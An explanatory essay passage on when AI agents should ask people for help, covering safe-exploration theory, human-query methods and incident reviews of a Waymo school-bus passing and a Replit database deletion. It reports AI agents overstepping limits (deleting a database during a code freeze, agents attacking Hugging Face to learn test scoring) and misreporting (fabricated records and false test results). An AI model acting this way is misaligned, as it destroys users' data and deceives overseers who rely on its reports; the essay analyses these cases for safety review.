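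Cohen and colleagues also explain that a mentor may avoid dangers she can't recognise, because a dangerous series of actions may be too complicated or unfamiliar to occur to her. The office manager would never think of rewriting the shared drive's index, but she might approve it if the agent proposed it. So asking her what she would do can be safer than asking her to approve an action the agent has chosen.

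However, Mentee's guarantee only compares it with the mentor from Mentee's current position. The guarantee can therefore hold even if Mentee is already in a trap, because the mentor would do no better from there. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that only Mentee's exploration is safe. Mentee could still draw a wrong conclusion from what it has seen and destroy itself while taking the action it rates best.

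### Deciding when to ask

In their 2024 work on avoiding catastrophe, Plaut and colleagues set a stricter goal, keeping the total risk low from the first step. At each step, their agent sees its situation, *x*, and either acts or asks. If it asks, it immediately learns what the mentor would do in *x*, and that action is carried out. The agent gets no other feedback, so it never learns how risky an action was. The setup withholds this because in real life one sees only whether disaster struck.

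Let μ(*x*, *y*) be the probability that action *y* avoids catastrophe in situation *x*. The probability of avoiding catastrophe on all *T* steps is the product of these values. Regret is the mentor's probability of doing so minus the agent's. If the mentor's probability is 99% and the agent's is 95%, the regret is 0.04. As *T* grows, both the regret and the share of steps on which the agent asks should fall to zero.

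To ask less often, the agent has to reuse old answers. Plaut and colleagues assume *local generalization*, which means that an answer about one situation is nearly as good in a similar one. If π(*x*) is the mentor's action in situation *x*, then for any other situation *x*′,

|μ(*x*, π(*x*)) − μ(*x*, π(*x*′))| ≤ *L* × (distance between *x* and *x*′),

where *L* is a constant. The agent first chooses an action using what it has learned about the mentor. It then finds the most similar situation in which the mentor recommended that same action. If even that one is too different, the agent asks.

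Suppose the design firm's agent describes each folder only by the number of months since anyone last opened it. The office manager has told it to keep a folder last opened two months ago and delete one last opened nine months ago. Let *L* be one percentage point per month, and let the agent ask whenever the gap is more than one month.

| Months unopened | Action the agent has in mind | Nearest folder with that answer | Gap | What the agent does |
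|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Keep | 2 months | 1 month | Keeps it |
| 5 | Delete | 9 months | 4 months | Asks |
| 3 | Delete | 9 months | 6 months | Asks |
| 8 | Delete | 9 months | 1 month | Deletes it |

The agent knows enough to keep folders between one and three months old and to delete those between eight and ten. For folders between three and eight months old, it has to ask whether it plans to keep them or delete them. It also asks before deleting a three-month-old folder, although it has an answer about a very similar one, because that answer was "keep".

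If local generalization holds, acting without asking adds at most one percentage point of risk, and only when the manager would have chosen differently. The total extra risk is therefore at most *L* × (largest allowed gap) × (number of wrong choices). An agent that will run for longer has to use a smaller gap.

But the eight-month-old folder is the old campaign folder, which the contractor's script still reads. That makes it very different from the nine-month-old folder. An agent that looks only at age will miss this difference and delete the folder without asking the manager, so she can't help even if she knows about the script.

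Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, discuss a similar case, in which two spots on an X-ray measure 3 and 3.1 millimetres. If the risk of cancer jumped at 3 millimetres, a good description would have to treat the two spots as very different. Their agent must measure perfectly how far each situation is from the ones it has asked about, though it doesn't need such a description. They compare this requirement to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, which nobody has yet built.

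### When the agent can stop asking

The 2024 work shows that, in general, an agent that asks on a shrinking share of steps is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if the mentor would certainly avoid one. It also shows that if the mentor's way of choosing is simple enough to learn, both the agent's regret and the share of steps on which it asks can fall to zero.

To prove the negative result, Plaut and colleagues divide a line of situations into many short sections. In each section, one action is safe and the other carries a small risk that is highest in the middle of the section. The safe action varies between sections with no pattern, so the agent can't use an answer about one section to work out which action is safe in the next.

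Suppose there are 10,000 sections and *L* is 1. Over a million steps, the agent asks 1,000 questions, so at least 9,000 sections contain no question. The agent can only guess in those sections, and it chooses wrongly on about 450,000 steps. Each wrong choice has an average one in 40,000 chance of causing catastrophe, so the agent has about a one in 77,000 chance of avoiding it over the whole run.

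Real people are usually more predictable than that. If the office manager deletes everything older than some cut-off, the agent can infer a lot about other folders from her answer about one. The positive result applies when the agent knows a suitably limited set of rules that contains the mentor's rule. Theorists measure how limited a set is by its VC dimension, the largest number of situations for which the rules allow every combination of answers. Cut-off rules have a VC dimension of one, because no cut-off would delete a three-month-old folder and keep a nine-month-old one.

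A finite VC dimension is enough if the situations arrive with some randomness. If an opponent can choose each folder's age exactly, the theorem needs a stricter condition, because the opponent can keep choosing ages close to the cut-off, which the agent hasn't yet located precisely.

The agent gives each possible rule a weight and lowers the weight of rules that disagree with the mentor's answers. It asks some questions at random to keep learning, and others because the situation is unfamiliar.

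Even so, the agent may need to ask for a very long time. In the improved version from 2025, the upper limit on the share of steps at which the agent asks shrinks roughly in proportion to *T*^(−1/(2*n* + 2)), where *T* is the number of steps and *n* is the number of features that describe a situation. Leaving out constants and slower-changing terms, the limit after a million steps is about 3% with one feature and 53% with ten. To cut the limit tenfold, the run must be 10,000 times longer with one feature and 10²² times longer with ten. An agent might ask less often than these limits allow, but the proof gives little reason to expect an office agent to need much less help within its working life.

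### Doing something useful as well

An agent that only avoids catastrophe may achieve very little. In 2025, Plaut and colleagues extended the theory to agents that also earn rewards and whose actions affect what happens next. In one example, an untried action leads to "Heaven", where rewards are high forever, and another leads to "Hell", where they are low forever.

Here, regret compares two runs from the same starting point, one by the agent and one by the mentor. An agent that goes to Hell while the mentor goes to Heaven has a regret of *T* − 1, almost the maximum. The same agent would be asymptotically optimal, since nothing it does in Hell makes any difference.

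Plaut and colleagues prove that the regret in rewards is at most *T* + 1 times the limit on the total extra risk in the earlier model. Since that limit falls to zero, the average regret per step does too, although the total may still grow. The share of steps on which the agent asks a question again falls to zero. To their knowledge, this is the first such guarantee for an agent that can face infinitely many situations, cannot start over, and can make permanent mistakes.

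### What the mentor has to be like

The table compares these assumptions with the four conditions for a useful answer. The middle column gives weaker versions under which at least part of the theory still holds.

| Condition | What the proofs assume | What they can tolerate | What they can't |
|---|---|---|---|
| She knows the answer | She always has an action to suggest | Actions that are safe but not the best | "I don't know", or a mentor who takes serious risks herself |
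| She replies in time | Her answer arrives before the agent acts | A delay during which nothing changes | An answer that arrives after the agent has had to act |
| She understands the question | She responds to the agent's exact situation | An occasional slight misreading | Slight misreadings that continue, or one serious misreading |
| She answers correctly | She follows a fixed rule from a known set | A mistake that is part of her rule, which the agent copies | Random slips, except in Mentee's case |

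The mentor needn't be an expert, because the agent's results are compared with hers. But the agent may therefore be no safer than she is. If she runs a 0.01% risk of catastrophe at each step, she has a 37% chance of getting through 10,000 steps without one, and an agent with no regret has the same chance. Plaut and colleagues (2024) recommend a mentor who is almost always safe, and suggest that if none exists, it may be better not to use AI for the job.

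Plaut and colleagues describe a proof by Kosoy (2019) that an agent will eventually do as well as possible if its mentor takes only safe actions and sometimes happens to choose the best one. The proof assumes that there are finitely many situations and possible worlds.

None of these mentors ever says "I don't know". An office agent that got that answer could leave the folder alone, but the proofs don't assume that a harmless action is always available.

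In the 2025 proof, the agent can learn the mentor's rule even if each answer arrives just after the agent has acted, but preventing catastrophe requires the answer first. If the office manager replies at five about a folder that the agent deleted at four, the agent can still use her answer for the next folder. The theory counts decisions rather than minutes, so a long wait does no harm if nothing changes in the meantime. That is roughly the case for an unused folder, but not for a car waiting in an intersection.

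The proofs assume that the mentor sees the situation directly, so she can't misread a message from the agent. Suppose instead that the agent's wording leads her to think a folder is half a month older than it is. With the earlier value of *L*, following her answer adds at most half a percentage point of risk. One such misreading may be tolerable, but after 1,000 of them the chance of avoiding catastrophe could be below 1%. The number of questions keeps growing even as their share of all steps falls, so the proofs no longer guarantee that the total risk vanishes.

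A random slip can cause more than one mistake. Suppose she means "keep" but types "delete" about a five-month-old folder. The agent now has an example of deletion at five months, so it may delete any folder between four and six months old without asking. The slip also violates the 2025 proof's assumption that some rule in the known set fits all her answers. Mentee works better with slips because it treats the mentor's choices as probabilities, but it is then guaranteed only to do as well as a mentor who slips.

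The proofs all still hold if the person makes the same mistake every time. The theory treats the mistake as part of her rule, so repeating it adds nothing to the agent's regret.

The proofs also don't cover people who approve whatever they are shown, as most of Anthropic's testers did. The mentor in these proofs names an action without hearing what the agent plans to do, so the guarantees don't apply to an agent that only asks people to approve its plans.

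### Asking about imagined situations

A mentor answers questions about situations the agent is already in. Earlier work tried to ask about dangerous situations before the agent reached them. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) presents a method called ReQueST, in which the agent learns a simulator of its surroundings, invents behaviour inside it, and asks a person to label each step good, unsafe or neutral. The agent learns to predict the labels, invents new behaviour, and asks again until the person is satisfied with its predictions.

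The agent looks for four kinds of behaviour: what it is least sure how to label, what it expects the person to like, what it expects them to dislike, and what differs most from anything already labelled. Showing the person behaviour it expects them to like can reveal that the agent has misunderstood the goal.

Reddy and colleagues also had to keep the invented behaviour realistic. An agent that optimises only for how informative a question is may produce scenes that a person can't make sense of, but requiring strict realism may prevent it from ever showing anything unusual.

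In a simple navigation task, the agent learned to recognise every unsafe state and never entered one when deployed. Agents trained by the comparison methods failed 75% of the time. But a program played the person, and the simulator learned from an agent moving at random through the real task environment, so the method still relied on real trials. Reddy and colleagues noted that safe demonstrations by an expert could replace the random moves.

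Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022) tried this with real people in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*. Twenty contractors spent a total of 160 hours exploring a three-dimensional arena while trying not to fall off its edge. The researchers used the recordings to train a simulator that produced short videos of imagined behaviour. They then collected ten hours of ratings, in which a contractor drew a curve showing how good or bad each moment of a video was.

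The resulting agent collected two of the arena's three apples on average. Training it involved 3 to 20 times fewer falls than training a standard reinforcement learner. Most of the remaining falls were by the contractors as they explored, and Rahtz and colleagues hadn't tried very hard to prevent them.

When the researchers removed every recording that contained a fall and repeated the process, the agent was about as safe as before, even though the simulator had no examples of falls to learn from. The instructions told contractors to rate moments near the edge as bad, so their answers contained information that was missing from the agent's own data.

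The method depends on people recognizing when a video shows danger or is heading towards it. That is easy with a cliff, but a video of the campaign folder disappearing would look harmless to anyone who didn't know about the script. Of the 170 hours of human work, 160 went into exploring rather than answering questions, so people had largely replaced the agent's trials with more careful ones of their own.

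### Asking after the trial

PAINT, a method Xie, Tajwar and colleagues (2022) introduced in *When to Ask for Help*, asks its questions later still. It is for robots that get stuck while learning, for example by knocking an object off a table. The robot learns to predict when it can no longer recover by itself, and then calls a person to put things back. While there, the person also labels some of the states the robot has passed through as reversible or irreversible.

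The person needs to label only a few of the states on the robot's path. Once the robot is in an irreversible state, every later state is irreversible too, until the person steps in. The robot can therefore ask about the middle of its path, then the middle of whichever half contains the change, and repeat this until it finds the first irreversible state. For a path of 500 steps, this takes about nine questions instead of 500.

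In a simulated maze, PAINT needed about 3,260 labels for 200,000 states. In two simulated robot-arm tasks, it needed 80 and 124 interventions, or about one for every 25,000 steps. Xie and colleagues report that earlier methods needed up to 15 times as many. They left tests on real robots to future work.

These questions make later trials less frequent, but they can't replace the first trials, because the robot learns what is irreversible partly by getting stuck. "Irreversible" also means only that the robot can't undo the damage. A person may still be able to, for example by picking an object up off the floor, but nobody can restore the only copy of a client's drafts once it is lost.

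Asking so few questions also makes each wrong answer more serious. Suppose a robot gets stuck at step 100 of a 512-step path, and the person mistakenly labels step 256 as reversible. The search moves on to the second half, and the robot wrongly learns that more than 150 irreversible states are reversible. If the person had labelled every state separately, the same mistake would have affected only one state.

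## How can a reviewer tell whether asking would have worked in a particular case?

Proofs about mentors cover thousands of questions at once, but a reviewer usually has a single action that went wrong and wants to know whether asking first would have prevented it.

### Reconstructing the exchange

Before estimating any probabilities, the reviewer should write down three things:

1. **The question the agent faced.** It has to be one the agent could have written from what it had seen. "Does anything still use this folder?" is fair, because the design firm's agent knew that nobody had opened the folder for months. "Does the contractor's script read this folder every quarter?" is unfair, because the agent had never heard of the script.
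2. **The respondent.** This is the person the agent would probably have asked, who may not be the person who turned out to know.
3. **The deadline.** It has to leave time to act on the answer, so for the campaign folder it was half past two and not four o'clock. If the agent claims there was no time at all, the reviewer can apply the urgency test first.

The result can depend greatly on who is asked. Suppose the contractor certainly knows about his script but has only a 50% chance of replying in time. The office manager has an 80% chance of replying in time but only a 30% chance of having heard of the script. Either would understand the question 90% of the time and then answer correctly 95% of the time. Asking the contractor would have had a 43% chance of working, and asking the manager a 21% chance. If the agent had a 20% chance of thinking of the contractor and would otherwise have asked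 the manager, the overall chance is 25%. The manager could also have passed the question on to the contractor, if she had time.

Sometimes the right person to ask is obvious. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test attacked the AI company Hugging Face, apparently to learn how the test would score them. OpenAI's staff already knew how the scoring worked.

### Multiplying the conditions

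Now suppose the agent needed to know something closer to the office manager's own work, such as whether the firm had promised the client to keep the old drafts. The reviewer puts the chance that she knows at 90%. If she knows, there is an 80% chance that she replies in time. If she replies, there is a 90% chance that she has understood the question, and if she has understood it, a 95% chance that she answers correctly. The chance that asking would have worked is then

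0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.62.

Each estimate is at least 80%, yet asking would have failed 38% of the time. The reviewer needs two more estimates to work out how asking would have failed. Suppose the manager is as likely to reply when she doesn't know the answer as when she does, and that when she replies without knowing, she admits it half the time and guesses the other half.

| What happens | Chance | Result |
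|---|---|---|
| She knows, replies in time, understands and answers correctly | 61.6% | Success |
| She knows but doesn't reply in time | 18.0% | Visible failure |
| She doesn't know and doesn't reply in time | 2.0% | Visible failure |
| She doesn't know and admits it | 4.0% | Visible failure |
| She doesn't know and guesses | 4.0% | Silent failure |
| She knows but misreads the question | 7.2% | Silent failure |
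| She understands but answers wrongly | 3.2% | Silent failure |

Visible failures add up to 24% and silent ones to 14%. The 14% is slightly too high, because some guesses and misreadings would produce the right answer by luck. Still, almost one in five of the answers the agent received would be wrong, even though the manager answers correctly 95% of the time when she knows the answer and understands the question.

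The split matters because a visible failure can still prevent the harm. If the agent would have left the drafts alone until it heard from her, they would have been safe if she had answered correctly or had not replied. Asking had a 62% chance of supplying the fact, but about an 86% chance of saving the drafts. The 86% figure applies only when waiting does no harm.

Each probability has to fit the circumstances in which the question arose. Suppose a fifth of occasions are hectic, and the manager replies in time on 40% of those and 90% of the rest, for an average of 80%. If the agent needed to ask on a hectic afternoon, the right figure is 40%, and the chance that asking would have worked falls from 62% to 31%.

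The estimates are also rough. If each one could be off by five percentage points, the result could be anywhere from 49% to 77%. The reviewer can reasonably conclude that asking would probably have worked, but reporting 62% would suggest more precision than the estimates support. The calculation is more useful for finding the weakest condition. The figure would rise to 77% if the manager always replied in time, but only to 65% if the manager never made a mistake after understanding the question.

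### A robot that learned whom to ask

Rosenthal and colleagues built some of these estimates into their 2011 model of robots that lose track of where they are. The model is a kind of *partially observable Markov decision process* (POMDP), a standard way to describe decisions by an agent that is unsure of its current situation. The robot keeps a probability for each place it might be, updates these probabilities after each action and observation, and chooses actions based on their expected reward.

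The new version is called a HOP-POMDP, for "human observation provider". People in nearby offices can tell the robot where it is, though not where to go, and the robot can ask only the person whose office it is standing outside. Each person has an availability α, an accuracy η and a cost of asking λ. A question has three possible outcomes:

- a correct reply, with probability αη
- a wrong reply, with probability α(1 − η)
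- no reply, with probability 1 − α

If someone's availability is 70% and their accuracy is 90%, the robot gets a correct reply 63% of the time, a wrong one 7% and none 30%. These correspond to the success, silent failure and visible failure in the office manager's table. The model combines knowing, understanding and answering correctly into a single accuracy figure, which is simpler but doesn't show which of the three to improve.

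The model penalizes the robot by λ only when the person replies, on the assumption that an unanswered request bothers nobody. This makes the robot more likely to ask people who are seldom there. The assumption is doubtful for an office manager, who may be distracted by reading the agent's message but not have time to reply.

Rosenthal and colleagues applied the model to part of their own building, using availability data from a study of 78 offices. The map had 60 points, 37 of them offices. The robot planned a longer route than necessary because more people along it were likely to be in their offices. An office agent could similarly start on the shared drive in the morning, when the office manager is usually at her desk, and leave work that needs no answers until the afternoon.

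A new robot has no data on how often each person is available or answers correctly, so it has to learn both while it works. It sometimes takes a random action to gather information and otherwise follows its current plan. After each question, it adjusts its estimates. This is harder when the robot is lost, because it can't determine whose door it is at. If it estimates a 75% chance that it is outside the first office and a 25% chance that it is outside the second, and nobody answers, it counts three-quarters of an unanswered question against the first person and one-quarter against the second.

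Working out a new plan takes a lot of computation, so the robot does it only when an estimate has clearly changed. Suppose its plan assumes that someone replies 70% of the time, and they have answered 28 of 50 questions. The robot expected 35 replies and 15 silences, so it calculates

(28 − 35)²/35 + (22 − 15)²/15 = 4.7.

A figure above 3.84 is unlikely to be due to chance, at the usual 95% level, so the robot makes a new plan. If the person had answered 30 of the 50, the figure would have been 2.4, and the robot would have kept the old plan.

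The main test used two simulated people. The robot chose between two actions, one for each person's office, and reached the intended office 75% of the time. Its next move earned 10 points if it suited the office the robot had reached, and lost 10 otherwise. Each reply took one point off the score. A robot that never asked and always assumed it had reached the intended office would average 5 points.

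The first person was available 70% of the time and the second 40%. The robot started by assuming that neither ever replied. After 5,000 runs, it estimated their availability at 67% and 41%. It sometimes attributed the second person's silence to the first and the first person's replies to the second, which would explain why the first estimate was slightly low and the second slightly high. In a further test, both people were right only half the time, and the robot learned the first person's accuracy faster because it visited that office more often.

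However, the learning robot averaged only 3.0 points, compared with 5.6 for a robot that knew the true figures from the start and 4.7 for one that always followed its current best plan, without random actions. Rosenthal and colleagues still prefer their method because the robot without random actions scored very low when it first chose the path with lower availability. The estimates also took 1,000 to 2,000 runs to become accurate, and few office managers will answer that many questions from one agent.

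### What a log of questions can supply

An office agent has one advantage over the robot, which is that it knows whom it asked. It can record the text of each question, the recipient, the deadline, the reply and when it came, and later whatever turned out to be true. Suppose the design firm's agent has three months of such records for the office manager:

| Stage | Number of questions |
|---|---|
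| Sent to her | 120 |
| Answered before the deadline | 96 |
| Answered with something other than "I don't know" | 84 |
| Answer could be checked later | 50 |
| Answer was correct | 42 |

She replied in time to 80% of the questions, gave a definite answer in 87.5% of those replies, and was right in 84% of the answers that the agent could check. Multiplying these rates gives a 59% chance that a similar question would get a correct answer. There is a 30% chance of a visible failure (no timely reply or no definite answer) and an 11% chance of a silent one (a wrong answer). The log starts with replies because the agent can't tell whether someone who never replied knew the answer. This doesn't affect the result, as long as each rate counts only the questions that passed the previous stage.

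With 50 checked answers, her true accuracy could plausibly be between about 71% and 93%. If the reviewer separates questions about client promises from questions about scripts, the comparison with the case at hand becomes fairer, but each group has fewer answers, so the estimates are less certain. The reviewer may learn more from reading the eight wrong answers than from the percentage, because they can show whether she misread the questions or was misinformed.

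Some of her mistakes will also be missing from the log. Somebody may complain if she wrongly tells the agent to delete a folder, but nobody finds out if she wrongly tells it to keep a useless one. The checked answers are therefore not a random sample of all her answers. The logged questions are also not a random sample of what the agent might have asked. If it usually asks about puzzling folders, her record may understate how well she would have answered an easy question it never asked.

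A company can get some of the missing evidence by replaying old cases whose correct answers are now known. It shows people what the respondent saw at the time and asks the same question again. If they wrongly call a dangerous situation safe in 2 of 200 replays, the true error rate is probably between 0.1% and 3.6%. That range is wide for a fleet of agents that asks thousands of questions a day, but a reviewer would know even less without the test.

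### The school bus in Austin

On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, asked a person a factual question and got the wrong answer. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account, based partly on video.

At about 7:55 a.m., a school bus had stopped on East Oltorf Street to pick up pupils, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. The empty Waymo car was coming the other way on the same undivided road, where Texas law requires drivers in both directions to stop. It was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" to a remote assistant in Novi, Michigan, who replied "No". The car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the stopped bus, and there was no crash.

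The reviewer doesn't have to imagine the question, the respondent or the reply here, but much of the rest is unknown.

| Condition | What the NTSB's account establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant knew the answer | The signals were active | What the assistant could see of them |
| The reply came in time | It arrived while the car was still stopped | How long it took, and how old the images were |
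| The assistant understood the question | The wording of the question | Which part of it the assistant was answering |
| The reply was correct | It was wrong | Why it was wrong |

The question had two parts, so "No" could have meant that the vehicle wasn't a school bus or that its signals weren't active. Asking "Can you see a stop arm or flashing red lights on the bus?" would have removed one of these meanings. Even that question might not have helped if the picture was poor or the assistant answered without looking properly.

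The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey raised two other possible explanations, that the assistant lacked a US driving licence or that a slow connection had delivered outdated information. The first looks less likely because the assistant was in the US. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that about half of Waymo's assistants work in Arizona and Michigan and the rest in the Philippines, and that Waymo required those in the Philippines to hold only a local licence. An ordinary delay of 150 milliseconds wouldn't explain the answer, though a frozen image or an unusually long delay might.

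The senator's office also asked why the car followed the advice, since Waymo had told the office that the driving system can reject an assistant's suggestions. If the system had put the chance that the signals were active at 90%, and the assistant's accuracy at 95%, the updating calculation used earlier for the folder would still give a 32% chance that they were active after a "No". Nobody outside Waymo knows what probability the system actually assigned. But the car was already stopped where the law required it to stop, so staying there was a good option while the question was unresolved. It could have waited until the bus folded in its stop arms, or asked a second person.

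This one wrong reply doesn't show that asking rarely works. A person looking at a clear picture should usually be able to tell whether a school bus has its lights flashing, so a reviewer judging beforehand might reasonably have expected the question to succeed. Waymo could use its records to find out how often assistants are wrong.

The wrong reply also doesn't explain Waymo's other school bus violations. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes an earlier software defect that could let cars stopped for a school bus drive on while its lights or stop arm were still active. The report's description of the defect doesn't attribute it to advice from a person. Waymo had updated all the affected cars by 10 December 2025, a month before the incident on East Oltorf Street.

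Investigators had not settled the causes months later. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* reports that the NTSB added a 25 March incident to the same investigation. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that in November 2026 NHTSA began examining whether the software fix had been adequate, since most of the violations had happened after Waymo said the fix was complete. Waymo replied that it had improved its cars' behaviour and had received no citations since March.

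In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expects the NTSB's final report 12 to 24 months after the investigation began in January 2026, which means between early 2027 and early 2028. He also warns against naming a root cause before the agency does. The headline of School Bus Fleet's *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026) does this, although the article explains that the NTSB has yet to determine the probable cause. The assistant's reply was certainly wrong, but whether "human error" is a good description depends on what the assistant saw and how Waymo's system presented the question.

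Koopman mentions other things Waymo could have done before the car had to ask anyone. It could have put safety drivers in its cars, or used online bus-tracking services to avoid school buses. The Austin school district had asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while school buses were running, and Waymo refused. A reviewer who considers only the exchange with the assistant would miss these earlier opportunities.

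### The Replit deletion

In July 2025, a coding agent made by Replit deleted a company's database during a "code freeze", a period when nobody is supposed to change the software. Chen (2026) reports in *AI Can Delete Your Data* that the database held records of about 1,200 executives and nearly as many companies. Raj identifies the company as the startup SaaStr in *Claude's AI agent goes rogue, deletes firm's entire database in 9 seconds*. Both accounts are second-hand and Chen's is an opinion piece, so the details may be inaccurate.

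According to Chen, the agent had run into a minor problem with data queries. It could have asked the user at least two questions. One is an information question, such as "Why are these queries failing?" The user may not have known, and might have needed the agent's help to find out. The other is a permission question: "May I run a command that changes the database?" For that one, the conditions look much better:

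- The user knew whether he wanted changes during the freeze.
- Neither account mentions a deadline, so the agent could apparently have waited.
- Even a vague question would probably have been clear enough, because during a freeze the answer to any request for a change is no.
- It is hard to imagine him approving the deletion of his own database, unless he approved the request without reading it.

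So the data would very probably have survived if the agent had asked for permission. It would have survived even if nobody had answered, provided the agent waited, because nothing suggests that leaving the database alone would have done harm.

The case is unusual because the agent already had an answer in the freeze, which was a standing instruction. An agent that disregarded the freeze might also have disregarded a new "no". Pochampally's tests give some reason to think it would have obeyed, since none of the models took the forbidden action after a plain refusal, but those were different models in simulated tasks.

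Without the freeze, asking would have been less reliable. Chen reports that the agent had also produced more than 4,000 fake user records and false test results. Suppose it had written, "All tests pass. May I apply the database update?" A user who believed the first sentence could easily have said yes and unknowingly approved a deletion. A reviewer who reconstructs the question has to consider that the agent might have described the situation wrongly.

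### How reviews go wrong

Hindsight can make a question about scripts seem obvious. One remedy is to give a second reviewer only what the agent had seen before it acted, mixed in with nine similar cases that ended well. If this reviewer thinks the agent should have asked about scripts in all ten, that may be right, but the agent would then have to ask about every such folder, and the firm would have to be willing to answer each time. If the reviewer picks out only the campaign folder, something in the record distinguished it from the others.

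Hindsight can distort an agent's own explanation too. Raj reports that when the founder of PocketOS confronted the agent with the result of its deletion, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment and that it should have asked first. A language model can produce a convincing confession whether or not it had any doubts beforehand. Chen's claim that the Replit agent "panicked" is no easier to verify. The steps an agent took before a deletion are better evidence. If it searched the hosting provider's documentation for what the deletion would cover, for example, it had at least identified the right question.

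Reviewers also tend to imagine an ideal respondent, who knows the answer, is at their desk and reads every word. Asking that person always works, so every failure looks like the agent's fault for not asking. A reviewer can avoid this by naming an actual person and checking where they were that day, what they believed then and how they had answered similar questions. Interviewing them afterwards is less reliable. The office manager may sincerely say she would have told the agent to check with the contractor, but she now knows that the contractor mattered. Her messages from the week before could show whether she had ever heard of his script.

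The opposite error is to accept a trial because it turned out well. Suppose the agent deletes five folders without asking, and each deletion has an independent 10% chance of causing serious harm. There is a 59% chance that none of them does, even if every deletion was reckless. If none does, a reviewer who looks only at failures will never examine the deletions, and the agent's developers may take the results as evidence that it can safely ask less often.

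Likewise, the absence of a crash doesn't make it acceptable to pass the bus in Austin. Koopman rejects the argument that these incidents need no investigation because nobody has died. The Straits Times reports that in one of the 19 violations the Austin school district documented, a driverless car stopped briefly and then moved on while a pupil was crossing the street.

A bad result doesn't prove that the decision was bad. Stopping and asking was sensible for the Waymo car, even though the reply was wrong. Driving on after a single "No" is harder to defend.

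Some results also look good only because the harm hasn't appeared yet. If a reviewer checks a week after the campaign folder disappears and finds everything still working, that is weak evidence that no harm was done, because the contractor's script runs only once a quarter and may not have run yet.
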